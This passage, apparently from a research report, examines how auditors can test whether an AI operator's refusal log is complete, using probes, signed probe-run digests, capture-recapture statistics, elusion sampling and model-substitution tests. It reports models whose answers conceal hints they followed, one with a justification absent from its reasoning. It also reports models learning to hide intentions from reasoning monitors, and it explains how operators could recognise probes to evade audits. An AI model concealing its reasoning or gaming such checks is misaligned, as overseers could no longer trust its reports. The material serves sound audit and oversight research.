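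Each of these second records covers only some of the ways into a service, so an auditor also needs to know what all the ways in are. Reilly proposes a signed completeness attestation for an organisation's register of AI systems. In it, the organisation states what the register is meant to cover, how it looked for unregistered systems, and which gaps it already knows about. Reilly acknowledges that the attestation can't reveal an omitted system, but it gives an auditor a specific written claim to test. Reilly's draft excludes logs of individual requests, but an operator could use the same format to list every app, software version, test server and special customer connection that accepts requests, and name the second record for each.

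Sardianos and colleagues propose that the operator list which channels it records and which it doesn't, and publish the list before the system starts. An investigator could then tell evidence the operator never arranged to collect from evidence that later went missing. For Grok, the list would have included the public account on X, the chatbot interface on X, the standalone app and the website. Researchers' copies of public posts could serve as a partial second record of requests to the public account, but the other three channels would have needed second records of their own.

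## Testing completeness with probes and samples

An auditor who can't get an independent record of every request can still estimate how much of the log is missing. The auditor can send requests that the system should refuse and then look for them in the log. They can also compare the log with another incomplete list of refusals, such as user complaints, or read a random sample of the entries that the log doesn't mark as refusals. Each method gives an estimate with a margin of error, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the method's assumptions fail.

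### Probes

A probe is a test request whose sender knows what the log should contain afterwards. The auditor sends probes to create a second record of a small number of requests. Suppose the operator's software fails to log each refusal with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that all n refused probes reach the log is (1 − f)^n, so the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 95%.

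| Share of refusals lost | Refused probes needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Only refused probes count towards n. If the auditor sends 400 requests and the system answers 100 of them, n is 300. The auditor can still use the 100 answers to see what the system wrongly delivers and to check whether the log includes its answers.

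If all 300 refusals are in the log, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the operator loses less than about 1% of refusals. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of refusals checked. A clean result cannot show that the loss is zero. At a service that refuses 50,000 requests a month, a loss just under 1% would still mean nearly 500 missing entries a month. If one of the 300 is missing, the log is incomplete, but the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

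The formula also assumes that the probes resemble ordinary refusals. In the earlier example where the log was missing most of one language's refusals, an auditor who sent 300 probes in the other language would have found nothing wrong. An auditor can avoid this by sending a separate set of probes for each combination of language and entry point to the service. Four languages and five entry points make 20 combinations, so 59 refused probes for each comes to 1,180.

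Timing matters for the same reason. In Jing's test of a logging system, entries disappeared only when several processes wrote at once, so an auditor who sent single probes on a quiet night would probably have found a complete log. Sending all the probes in one busy minute would also be a mistake, because the result would mostly reflect that minute. The auditor should spread them over weeks and include the busiest hours.

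A larger problem is that the operator may recognise the probes and take care to log them. If it recognises a share r of them, the chance of finding a gap falls to 1 − (1 − f(1 − r))^n. With 300 probes and a 1% loss, recognising 90% of the probes cuts the auditor's chance from 95% to 26%. An operator that recognises all of them can pass the test with any number of ordinary refusals missing from the log. Probes are easy to recognise if they come from the auditor's own account, repeat the wording of a published test set, or arrive as a burst of harmful requests from a new user. An honest operator can also log probes differently by accident, for example by giving auditors a test account with more detailed logging.

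The auditor should also make sure that neither side can change its records afterwards. Before sending any probes, the auditor gives a third party a hash of the list of probes, so that the operator can't later accuse the auditor of making some up. After the test, the operator hands over the log for the whole period before it learns which requests were probes. If the auditor first asks about particular requests, the operator can add the missing entries before handing over the log. Each probe also needs its own wording, because otherwise a single logged refusal could seem to account for several probes.

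### Signed probe runs: the Refusal Digest

Sabey's July 2026 draft specifies a format, the Refusal Digest, for publishing probe results so that outsiders can check them. Each digest is a signed file that records one run of attacks on the software that governs a set of AI agents. This software decides, for example, which agent may take over an authority. Sabey took the format from a production system where such attacks run on a regular schedule.

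For each attack, the operator builds a fresh, isolated copy of the system, sets up the situation and attempts a step that the system should refuse. One of the draft's examples is an illegal amendment. If this attack succeeded, the system would write an "AmendmentRatified" entry to its ledger. Sabey calls such entries forbidden event types, and the digest names them for every attack. The system is supposed to refuse an illegal step before it writes anything, so after a refusal the ledger should contain only the setup. The digest includes the whole ledger and the system's exact error message. If the system lets an attack through, the digest has to report an "unexpected pass".

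An operator could run the attacks once, get a clean result and republish the same ledger every month. To prevent this, each run uses a new seed, a 32-byte value that determines the identifiers in the setup and the order of any steps without a fixed sequence. A ledger from an earlier run won't match the new seed. The attacks and their forbidden event types stay the same, so readers always know what the operator tested.

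Anyone who has the digest and the operator's public key can verify it offline in six steps:

1. Check that the file has the required fields, including an error message for every refused attack.
2. Recompute the hash of the file and check the operator's signature on it.
3. Recompute the hash of every ledger entry and check the entry's signature if it has one. Unsigned entries are allowed, but the verifier reports them.
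4. Confirm that no ledger for a refused attack contains a forbidden event type.
5. Recount the attacks and the refusals.
6. Recompute the identifiers and the order of steps from the seed, and confirm that the ledger used them.

A digest can pass all six steps and still contain a successful attack. A reader who wants to know whether the system refused every attack has to check separately that the number of refusals equals the number of attacks.

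The main limitation, which Sabey acknowledges, is that the operator runs the attacks and signs the results itself. The fourth step shows only that the forbidden entry is absent from a ledger the operator's own software wrote. If an attack succeeded and the software left out the entry, the digest could look the same, which is the problem Zhao's proof describes. Sabey expects later versions to allow independent parties to run the attacks and countersign.

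The seed is also limited as evidence because the operator chooses it. Sabey recommends computing each seed from the previous digest, which links the runs in order. But the operator also writes the timestamps, so it could still produce a month of linked runs in one afternoon and release one each day. Registering each digest with a transparency service shows that the digest existed by a certain date, but not that the run was recent. An operator could also repeat a failed run and publish only the clean one. Both tricks would be much harder if an auditor announced the seed just before each run and required the result within minutes.

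A digest also doesn't identify the exact version of the software that the operator tested, so an operator could test a carefully configured copy while its customers use another. A digest covers only the attacks in its suite at the time of the run, not ordinary users' requests between runs. The ledger doesn't fill that gap, because the system writes nothing to it when it refuses a step. An operator that publishes digests therefore still needs a suppression record for its production traffic, and an auditor still has to probe that record separately.

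### Comparing two incomplete lists

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch are marked. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of refusals. Suppose the log for March contains 400 refusals. Users have reported 150 refusals from the same month, and the auditor finds 120 of those in the log. If the reported refusals are typical, the log contains 120/150, or 80%, of all refusals, so about 500 occurred. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, which multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap (400 × 150 / 120). The log is then missing about 100 refusals, including 30 that users reported and an estimated 70 that are on neither list.

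*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also gives a less biased version by Chapman. Chapman's version adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives an estimate of 499 here. With the accompanying variance formula, the 95% interval runs from about 466 to 532, so the log would be between 75% and 86% complete. That interval reflects only chance and assumes the method's other conditions hold.

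One of those conditions is accurate matching. If ten of the 120 shared refusals fail to match because users retyped their prompts slightly differently, the overlap falls to 110, the estimate rises to 545 refusals, and the log looks only 73% complete. The lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of a refusal.

The hardest condition to meet is independence, which means that a refusal's chance of being in the log doesn't depend on whether a user reported it. Suppose 850 refusals occurred. In 450 of them, the user saw a clear message, and the software logged 360 of these. Users reported 150 of the 450, including 120 that were in the log. In the other 400, the user got a blank reply and took it for a fault, so nobody reported it, and the software logged only 40. The auditor again sees a log of 400, reports of 150 and an overlap of 120, and again concludes that the log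 is 80% complete, when it's 47% complete. The user reports measured how well the software logged visible refusals and gave no information about the blank replies.

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with an odds ratio. In the example, the odds that a refusal was in the log were 120 to 30 if it was reported and 280 to 420 if it was not, so the odds ratio is 6. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. The number of refusals on neither list is 70 (280 × 30 / 120) times the odds ratio.

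| Odds ratio | Refusals on neither list | All refusals | Completeness of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 465 | 86% |
| 1 | 70 | 500 | 80% |
| 2 | 140 | 570 | 70% |
| 6 | 420 | 850 | 47% |

The auditor's two lists are the same in all four rows, so they can't show which row is right. By themselves, they prove only that at least 430 refusals occurred. A ratio below 1 is possible if users complain most about the refusals that the software handles worst, such as answers that break off halfway and are logged as complete. The method then makes the log look less complete than it is.

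Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how many cases a disease register has missed. The study *Legionnaires' disease* compared official notifications in Wallonia, Belgium, with a list from microbiologists. But the microbiologists were also required to notify cases, so the same people could influence both lists. The study warned that this would make the notifications look more complete than they were. Complaints that reach the auditor through the operator's support desk carry a similar risk, because the staff who pass them on may also correct the log.

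A third list can reveal dependence between the other two. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used three sources on breast cancer: a registry of tissue examinations, cases discussed at medical team meetings, and cases found by screening. The three pairs of sources gave estimated totals of 766, 814 and 958. The highest estimate came from the meeting and screening lists. Their odds ratio was 0.52, which means a case on one list was less likely to be on the other. The researchers merged those two lists and compared the result with the registry, which gave an estimate of 803.

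*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, strongly recommends at least three sources, but it found only one study that had used that many. Estimates can still vary when more sources are used. With five sources on the nerve disease ALS, *Incidence and Geographical Variation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) in Southern Germany* estimated that the regional register was missing 18.9% of cases, but other methods and combinations of sources gave figures from 15.8% to 35.7%. An auditor who reports a single completeness figure for a refusal log should therefore also report how much it changes under other reasonable choices of method and sources.

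### Using a random sample as the second list

The auditor can avoid dependence between the lists by making the second one a random sample. It then doesn't matter how unrepresentative the first list is, because chance alone decides what goes into the second. Doerfler and colleagues call this sample an anchor stream, and apply the method to breast cancer recurrence among patients in Atlanta. Their first list consists of recurrences that hospitals reported, and their second comes from a review of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

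For a refusal log, the auditor would need a list of all requests, such as an independent gateway's record, and would review a random sample of them. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives a simple estimate for this design: the number of cases on the first list, plus the number found only in the sample divided by the sampling rate. Suppose the auditor reviews 2% of requests and finds ten refusals, two of which are not in the log. Dividing two by 2% gives about 100 missing refusals, so a log of 400 is again about 80% complete. With only two missing refusals found, though, the margin of error is very wide.

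The auditor should draw the sample only after the operator has closed the log. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends this order for disease testing, because people who know they were sampled may change their minds about volunteering for a test. Similarly, an operator that knew which requests the auditor would review could take care to log those.

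### Sampling the entries that aren't marked as refusals

The auditor can also look for refusals logged under another label, such as an ordinary answer or a technical error. Suppose the log has 200,000 entries that aren't marked as refusals. The auditor draws 1,500 at random, reads each request with its response, and finds nine refusals. That rate, 0.6%, implies about 1,200 mislabeled refusals among the 200,000, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of about 550 to 2,270.

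To turn this into a completeness figure, the auditor also needs the number of refusals that the log does mark. If it marks 4,800 of about 6,000 refusals, it is 80% complete, with an interval from 68% to 90%. If it marks only 400, the figure is 25%, with an interval from 15% to 42%. The rate of hidden refusals is 0.6% in both cases, so an operator that reports only this rate has not shown how complete the log is.

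Doerfler and colleagues use the same calculation when the first list contains only positive cases, as a list of refusals does. They also correct for the size of the population, because less remains unknown when the auditor has read a large share of the entries, and the interval should then be narrower. This correction narrows the interval by less than half a percent when the auditor reads 1,500 of 200,000 entries, but would narrow it by about 30% if there were only 3,000 entries.

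Their method assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, but when events are rare, even a few mistakes can badly distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of ordinary answers as refusals, a sample of 1,500 will produce about seven or eight false positives, which could account for most of the nine refusals found. If they also miss one real refusal in ten, the corrected estimate is (0.6% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or about 0.11%, which is roughly 220 hidden refusals instead of 1,200. The auditor can easily have other reviewers recheck the nine. Missed refusals are harder to find because they could be anywhere in the other 1,491 entries.

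An auditor can measure reviewers' mistakes by mixing in entries whose correct labels are already known. Zhao proposes a similar trial for a whole audit method but hasn't run it. Researchers would plant known violations, keep a complete reference copy of the records, delete some of the records, and count how often the method gave the right result, including how often it correctly classified a claim as undecidable.

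A sample can't reveal a request that has no entry, so it is best combined with probes or a second record. Reviewers also need the text of requests and responses, which a log of hashes doesn't provide. Even with the text, they will recognise a refusal much more easily than a deliberately weak or incomplete answer, and detecting such answers requires other tests.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

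Lawyers use this kind of sampling to check whether the other side has missed relevant documents. In American lawsuits, each side has to search its own emails and hand over the relevant ones. The documents that the search didn't select, or that reviewers judged irrelevant, are called the null set. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set and calculate what share is relevant. For a refusal log, the null set is the 200,000 entries that aren't marked as refusals.

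Favro, the court-appointed special master in a patent case between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL, ruled on such a test in the 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The null set had since grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. The order gives no confidence interval, but because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval runs from roughly 70 to 2,000.

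O2COOL then asked for one more keyword search of the null set. The search returned 28 documents, all of which Deal Genius judged relevant. None had been in the random sample, which Favro took as a reason to doubt the test. But the sample covered only about 0.4% of the null set, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28 even if the lawyers did everything right. A random sample can estimate how many items are missing, but finding particular ones usually takes a keyword search, which can't estimate the total. An auditor of a refusal log should therefore sample the unmarked entries and also search them for phrases such as "I can't help with that".

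Favro's other criticism was stronger. Deal Genius had collected the entire mailboxes of two employees, although the court had asked for only about four years of email. The null set therefore contained a huge number of documents that nobody would have expected to be relevant, which lowered the rate. An operator could lower the rate of hidden refusals in the same way, by including automated test messages or system checks among its ordinary answers. If 1,200 hidden refusals are among 2 million entries instead of 200,000, the rate falls from 0.6% to 0.06%, and a sample of 1,500 has a 41% chance of containing none. Before sampling, the auditor should agree with the operator on which entries count as requests.

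Favro notes that the two sides in a lawsuit may agree to stop searching if the rate is below a benchmark, such as 2%. The log with 400 marked refusals and about 1,200 hidden ones would meet that benchmark with a rate of 0.6%, although it is only 25% complete. Favro adds that a low rate can mislead when relevant documents are rare, as refusals usually are.

The usual sample sizes have the same weakness. According to Favro, lawyers typically read between 1,000 and 2,400 documents, for a margin of error of 2 percentage points. In a log with 200,000 unmarked entries, that margin is 4,000 refusals. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, argues that the sample size should instead depend on the number of relevant documents already found, the size of the null set, and the completeness that the test is meant to show. Suppose an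 operator has marked 400 refusals and wants to show that its log is at least 80% complete. The 200,000 unmarked entries can then contain at most 100 refusals, or 0.05%. To show this with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to read about 6,000 of those entries and find no refusals.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing only the null set can make a search look more complete than it is, and recommends also sampling the documents marked as relevant. If 100 of the 400 marked refusals turn out to be timeouts or duplicates, the log contains 300 of about 1,500 real refusals, and its completeness falls from 25% to 20%.

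### Below-the-line tests in money-laundering monitoring

Banks run a similar check on alerts. Their monitoring software scores transactions for signs of money laundering and sends those above a threshold to investigators. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) recommends in *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021) that larger institutions consider above-the-line and below-the-line testing, in which the bank raises and lowers the thresholds in a test environment and compares the results. Lowering a threshold shows which transactions the current setting leaves out. Investigators can then review a sample of them to see whether the bank should have reported any.

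Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, found such tests in use when it reviewed banks' systems for *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). One bank had gone further and built a machine-learning model that automatically dismisses alerts it scores as low-risk. Staff check a sample of the dismissed alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage dismissed wrongly. Operators of any AI system that dismisses alerts could do the same, provided they keep the dismissed alerts.

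Sampling dismissed alerts can't expose a broken rule that never creates an alert, like the one behind the Boston hospital's missing thyroid reminders. HKMA used a method that can catch such faults. It rebuilt the banks' detection rules from their written specifications, ran them separately, and compared the resulting alerts with those from the banks' own systems. Most of the rules worked as intended. The comparison requires the original transactions, and it would miss a fault in the specification itself because both sets of alerts would reflect it.

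In the best-documented case of below-the-line testing, the bank ignored the results. U.S. Bank limited how many alerts its software produced. It kept the limits because they let it employ fewer investigators, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. From 2007, the bank had investigators review samples of transactions just outside the limits. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity. The bank regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of the tested transactions, and sometimes as many as 80%, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

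Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012. It also hid the limits from its main regulator, and in 2013 its chief compliance officer removed references to them from a presentation for the chief executive. When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it generated another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 reports.

These figures also show why an auditor can't apply the rate from a below-the-line test to everything the software ignored. The tests covered transactions just outside the limits, where suspicious activity was most likely, and about half led to reports. The later review covered far more and produced about nine reports for every 100 alerts. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one report can cover several alerts and the review also included other failures in the bank's monitoring. If an auditor of a refusal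 log samples only entries with risk scores just below the refusal threshold, the rate they find will probably be much higher than the rate in the rest of the log.

A better design samples entries near the threshold separately from the rest and scales up each result. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 unmarked entries have scores near the threshold. The auditor reads 500 of these and finds 40 hidden refusals, which implies 800 in that group. A sample of 1,000 from the other 190,000 contains two, which implies another 380. The estimated total is 1,180, but most of the uncertainty comes from the second group, where the 95% interval runs from about 50 to 1,370. If the auditor reads more entries, most should come from that group.

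U.S. Bank had another rule that a test near the threshold would not have covered. If an account had triggered an alert within the past 90 days, the software created no new one, however suspicious the activity. FinCEN reported that a limited review of three detection rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. An auditor should sample each reason for suppression separately, because a well-set threshold is not evidence that a rule against repeat alerts also works well.

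The bank's own staff ran the below-the-line tests, and its managers could end them. An auditor who relies on an operator's internal sampling should ask for the results of every past round, the date of the last one, and, if the tests have stopped, the reason.

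## Withholding that is logged as an ordinary answer

Suppose the bank's engineer asks her assistant whether a patch for the payroll server is safe to install. The model says yes and leaves out a known fault that can corrupt the database. Under Kamimura's scheme, the log gains ATTEMPT and GENERATE entries because a request arrived and the system produced text. If 20 of the 930 answers in the earlier ledger of 1,000 attempts were like this one, every count would still balance. An independent gateway would also record a request and a reply, and a probe would produce the expected entry.

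The log also shows an ordinary answer when a system gives a vague or weakened reply, or when a different model answers and nobody tells the user. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan, distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses outright, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades or deflects. An event log depends on some component deciding to stop a request, but soft censorship can occur without that decision. To find soft censorship, an auditor has to compare the answer with something else, such as the model's own reasoning, a reference model's output or a list of facts.

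### Reasoning and answers in DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, returns both texts through its API, so an outsider can look for material that is in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, did this for 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article. The topics came from China Digital Times, an archive of censored material. In February and March 2025 they asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They used 20 topics unrelated to China for comparison, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

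Twelve of the 646 prompts (1.9%) produced neither reasoning nor an answer. Four of these returned an error with the message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned an empty text. For the rest, the researchers counted the prompt's keywords in each text and calculated a relevance score:

relevance score = (keywords in the answer / keywords in the reasoning) × 100

In 72 cases (11.1%) the score was zero, meaning the reasoning contained at least one keyword and the answer contained none. The rate was highest for topics about the legal system, politics and history, and it was higher for particular events than for general themes. A log that counted only errors and blank replies would have caught 12 of the 84 cases and recorded the other 72 as answers.

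None of the 20 comparison prompts scored zero, but 20 is too few to establish much. If R1 also dropped every keyword from 11% of its answers to ordinary prompts, a set of 20 would have a 9% chance of containing no such answer. The researchers' tests on the whole range of scores are better evidence. Sensitive topics scored lower than the comparison topics, for general themes (p = 0.029) and for particular events (p = 0.001). But keywords are a crude measure of content. An answer that names a protest but omits the deaths would pass, and a relevant answer in different words would fail.

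Qiu and colleagues also pasted R1's reasoning into another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. V3 used words that R1 did not, including "government", "transparency" and "fact", which the researchers read as a sign that R1 suppresses language about accountability. But the most common of these words was "review", and "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve" were also frequent. V3 received the reasoning with no question attached, so it may have treated the text as a draft and assessed it. If so, the method itself produced some of the difference in wording.

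Research on newer models has used lists of facts instead of reasoning text. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on 12 topics that are sensitive in China. They compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that discusses these topics freely, and had another model check the facts. DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an update of R1), MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. These scores are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers had picked the questions on which an older Qwen model did worst.

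One of their findings could help an auditor decide which GENERATE entries to read first. They showed two Qwen3 models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked the models to judge each one. The models identified false answers nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. The test excluded answers on which the researchers' measures of honesty disagreed, which probably included many half-complete answers.

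### Hints that the answer leaves out

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares models' reasoning with their answers on non-political questions. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions from the academic tests MMLU and GPQA. Each question came with a misleading hint of one of six types. For example, the prompt might say that a professor preferred a certain option, or that someone had found the answer through unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words that would acknowledge the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

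| | Answer acknowledges the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning acknowledges the hint** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| **Reasoning doesn't** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The share of cases in which only the reasoning acknowledged the hint differed greatly between models:

| Model | Cases in which it followed the hint | Only the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
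| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 903 | 92.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1,018 | 88.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 565 | 84.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 998 | 43.7% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 925 | 36.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 635 | 32.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 745 | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

The results also varied by type of hint. Models that followed a professor's opinion said so in both their reasoning and their answer 58.8% of the time, and only in their reasoning 38.7% of the time. When the hint was based on unauthorised access, they mentioned it only in their reasoning 62.7% of the time.

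Many of the omissions are less selective than the headline figure suggests. In most cases from the models with the highest rates, the visible answer was a single letter. Step-3.5-Flash, for instance, worked out that the right main bronchus is wider and more vertical than the left, which made option A correct. It then noted that C was the option marked in the answer key and replied "C". That reply omits both the hint and the anatomy. Reasoning that runs to thousands of words also has far more chances to contain a keyword than a one-letter answer. If acknowledgment in the reasoning were independent of acknowledgment in the answer, Young's totals would predict 6,194 reasoning-only cases, more than the 5,820 that occurred.

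A smaller group of answers is more troubling. On a question about urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning favoured one option on medical grounds, but the model chose the hinted option and supported it with a physiological explanation that appears nowhere in its reasoning. A user would have no reason to suspect the hint, and the log entry would look like any other. Young found such cases by reading about 60 responses and doesn't estimate how common they are.

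The 55.4% also covers only the 5,820 responses, about one in six, in which the model chose the hinted wrong option. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. In 6.5% of them, the model hit a limit on output length, which can cut off a mention of the hint. Young estimates that this adds at most about three percentage points. The estimate is hard to check, because the rates given for cut-off and complete responses, 65.6% and 47.4%, can't average to 55.4% if only 6.5% of responses were cut off.

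### What reasoning text can prove

A model's reasoning is generated text, like its answer, and nobody has established that it describes how the model reached that answer. It can leave out an influence, as it may have done in Young's 1,236 cases with no acknowledgment anywhere. It can also include things a good answer should omit, such as a wrong first guess or a private detail from a document. A difference between the two texts is therefore a reason to read the answer, but does not by itself show that the model withheld something. Comparing them also won't reveal an omission if the reasoning leaves out the same fact. Qiu and colleagues suspected this had happened with prompts about Chinese history. R1's answers to those prompts closely matched its reasoning, even though the researchers' other measures indicated that about a quarter of the prompts had triggered censorship.

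Auditors who rely on reasoning text could also make it less useful. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites research in which models learned to hide their intentions when training penalised "bad thoughts" in their reasoning. An operator penalised whenever a model's reasoning and answer differ has a motive to train the differences away, which would make the reasoning look cleaner without changing the answers.

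Outsiders often can't see the original reasoning anyway. OpenAI tells developers who use the gpt-oss models to filter, moderate or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users, because it can contain invented claims and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies. Young didn't test closed models such as Claude or Gemini, whose providers process the reasoning to varying degrees before releasing it. A regulator could require an operator to store the reasoning with the sealed originals of refused requests, but the operator's software would still write the stored copy.

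### Answers from an undisclosed model

When a provider quietly passes a request to a weaker model, the only sign in the log may be the model's name. After OpenAI began rerouting suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a user who had noticed slower and different answers turned on detailed logging. According to the user's unverified forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the log showed a completed response with no error, but the model field listed GPT-5.2. Kamimura's scheme could miss even this sign, because its optional model field is in the ATTEMPT entry and would therefore list the model the user requested. An operator should add the answering model's name to each GENERATE entry.

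If the provider puts the wrong name in that field, the auditor has to identify the model from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the available methods on models from 2024. One of the substitutes was a quantised copy of the same model, which stores its numbers at lower precision and is cheaper to run.

| Method | What it compares | Where it fails |
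|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The style of answers from two models | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on quantised copies |
| Asking the model its name | The reply with the advertised name | Gives only the model family, and a hidden instruction can change it |
| Model equality test | The spread of answers to the same prompts | No better than chance when a quantised copy writes 20% of the answers |
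| Benchmark scores | Accuracy with published results | Quantised copies score almost the same, and a provider can recognise the questions |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each word with a local copy's | Needs the model's weights and a provider that reveals the probabilities |

Cai and colleagues considered token probabilities the best software method for checking which model a provider is running, but the values shifted slightly between graphics cards and software versions. Even with randomness switched off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of two models, so a mismatch in the text is weak evidence that the provider is running a different model. The researchers considered the most robust option to be secure hardware that certifies which model is running. In their test it reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy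 load, but the provider has to agree to install it.

The newer tests allow for honest differences between providers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, need only the text of the answers and a local copy of the advertised model. Their test has four steps:

1. The local copy calculates how surprising it finds each word of an answer, s, and how surprising it would expect a word at that point to be, H. The answer's score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ², where σ² is the variance of the surprise at each word. A typical answer scores near zero.
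2. Providers use different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. The test finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, so that an honest change of this kind doesn't look like a swap.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold beforehand by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the strictest result.

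For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 5 in 200. If another model writes 10% of the answers, it contributes about 20 of the 200, and at least six answers in the batch have to stand out. The chance of an alarm depended heavily on which model did the writing:

| Model that wrote 10% of the answers | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 100% | 100% |
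| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows concern the same older model on different services, so an auditor can't assume that one detection rate applies to every host. Detection was harder with short answers, where 200 requests gave a 33% chance of detecting the outside host's version. When that version wrote only 5% of the long answers, the chance was 30% even with 400 requests.

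Across 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. But a service that openly added its own instructions to every prompt set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although it may have been running the right model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a different test, which flagged 78% of actual model swaps and 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of cases in which the same model had switched between minimal and high reasoning effort. For a suppression record, it may be correct to flag a change in effort, because an operator that lowers the effort on certain topics weakens the answer without changing the model.

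A test that needs a local copy of the model can't be used on closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test for relays, which resell access to models from several companies, including Claude and GPT models. It compares a relay's answers with a fingerprint built from a reference service. If the reference is the developer's own API, the comparison could expose a dishonest reseller, but it couldn't expose a developer that had changed the model behind that API. A model's fingerprint can also change. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that one model can take on another's.

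These tests were designed to catch a provider that swaps models to save money, but withholding follows a different pattern. Mei and colleagues assumed that the provider swaps models at random, and used ordinary conversations, code and mathematics as prompts. A provider that reroutes only questions about computer security would pass that audit however many requests it included, because none would trigger the switch. The auditor has to test the topics where withholding is likely separately, with a few hundred prompts for each. A provider can also recognise these prompts as an audit most easily.

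### The need for a baseline

A general duty to log omissions would produce an endless log, because every answer leaves something out. A reply about aspirin, for example, omits most of what pharmacologists know about it. A narrower duty is possible if it states what the answer should have contained, and there are several ways to set that baseline.

A written policy is the easiest to apply. An operator might promise that any answer about a lethal dose will include the maximum safe dose and the signs of an overdose, so a reviewer can check the nurse's answer for both. But the operator writes the policy, and leaving out information on a topic it doesn't cover never counts as a violation. An outsider can write the list instead, as Casademunt and colleagues did with their reference facts. Their list has about 17 facts per question, so a short, honest answer would miss most of them. Any gaps in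 GPT-4.1-mini's answers also become gaps in the list. Facts that an answer contradicts are better evidence than facts it doesn't mention.

The second candidate is a triggered rule. The operator logs an entry whenever a specific component changes an answer, such as when a filter deletes a passage or a router picks a weaker model. These events have a time and a cause, so they fit fairly easily into a suppression record. The entry could be an extra field on GENERATE, which would leave the completeness invariant intact.

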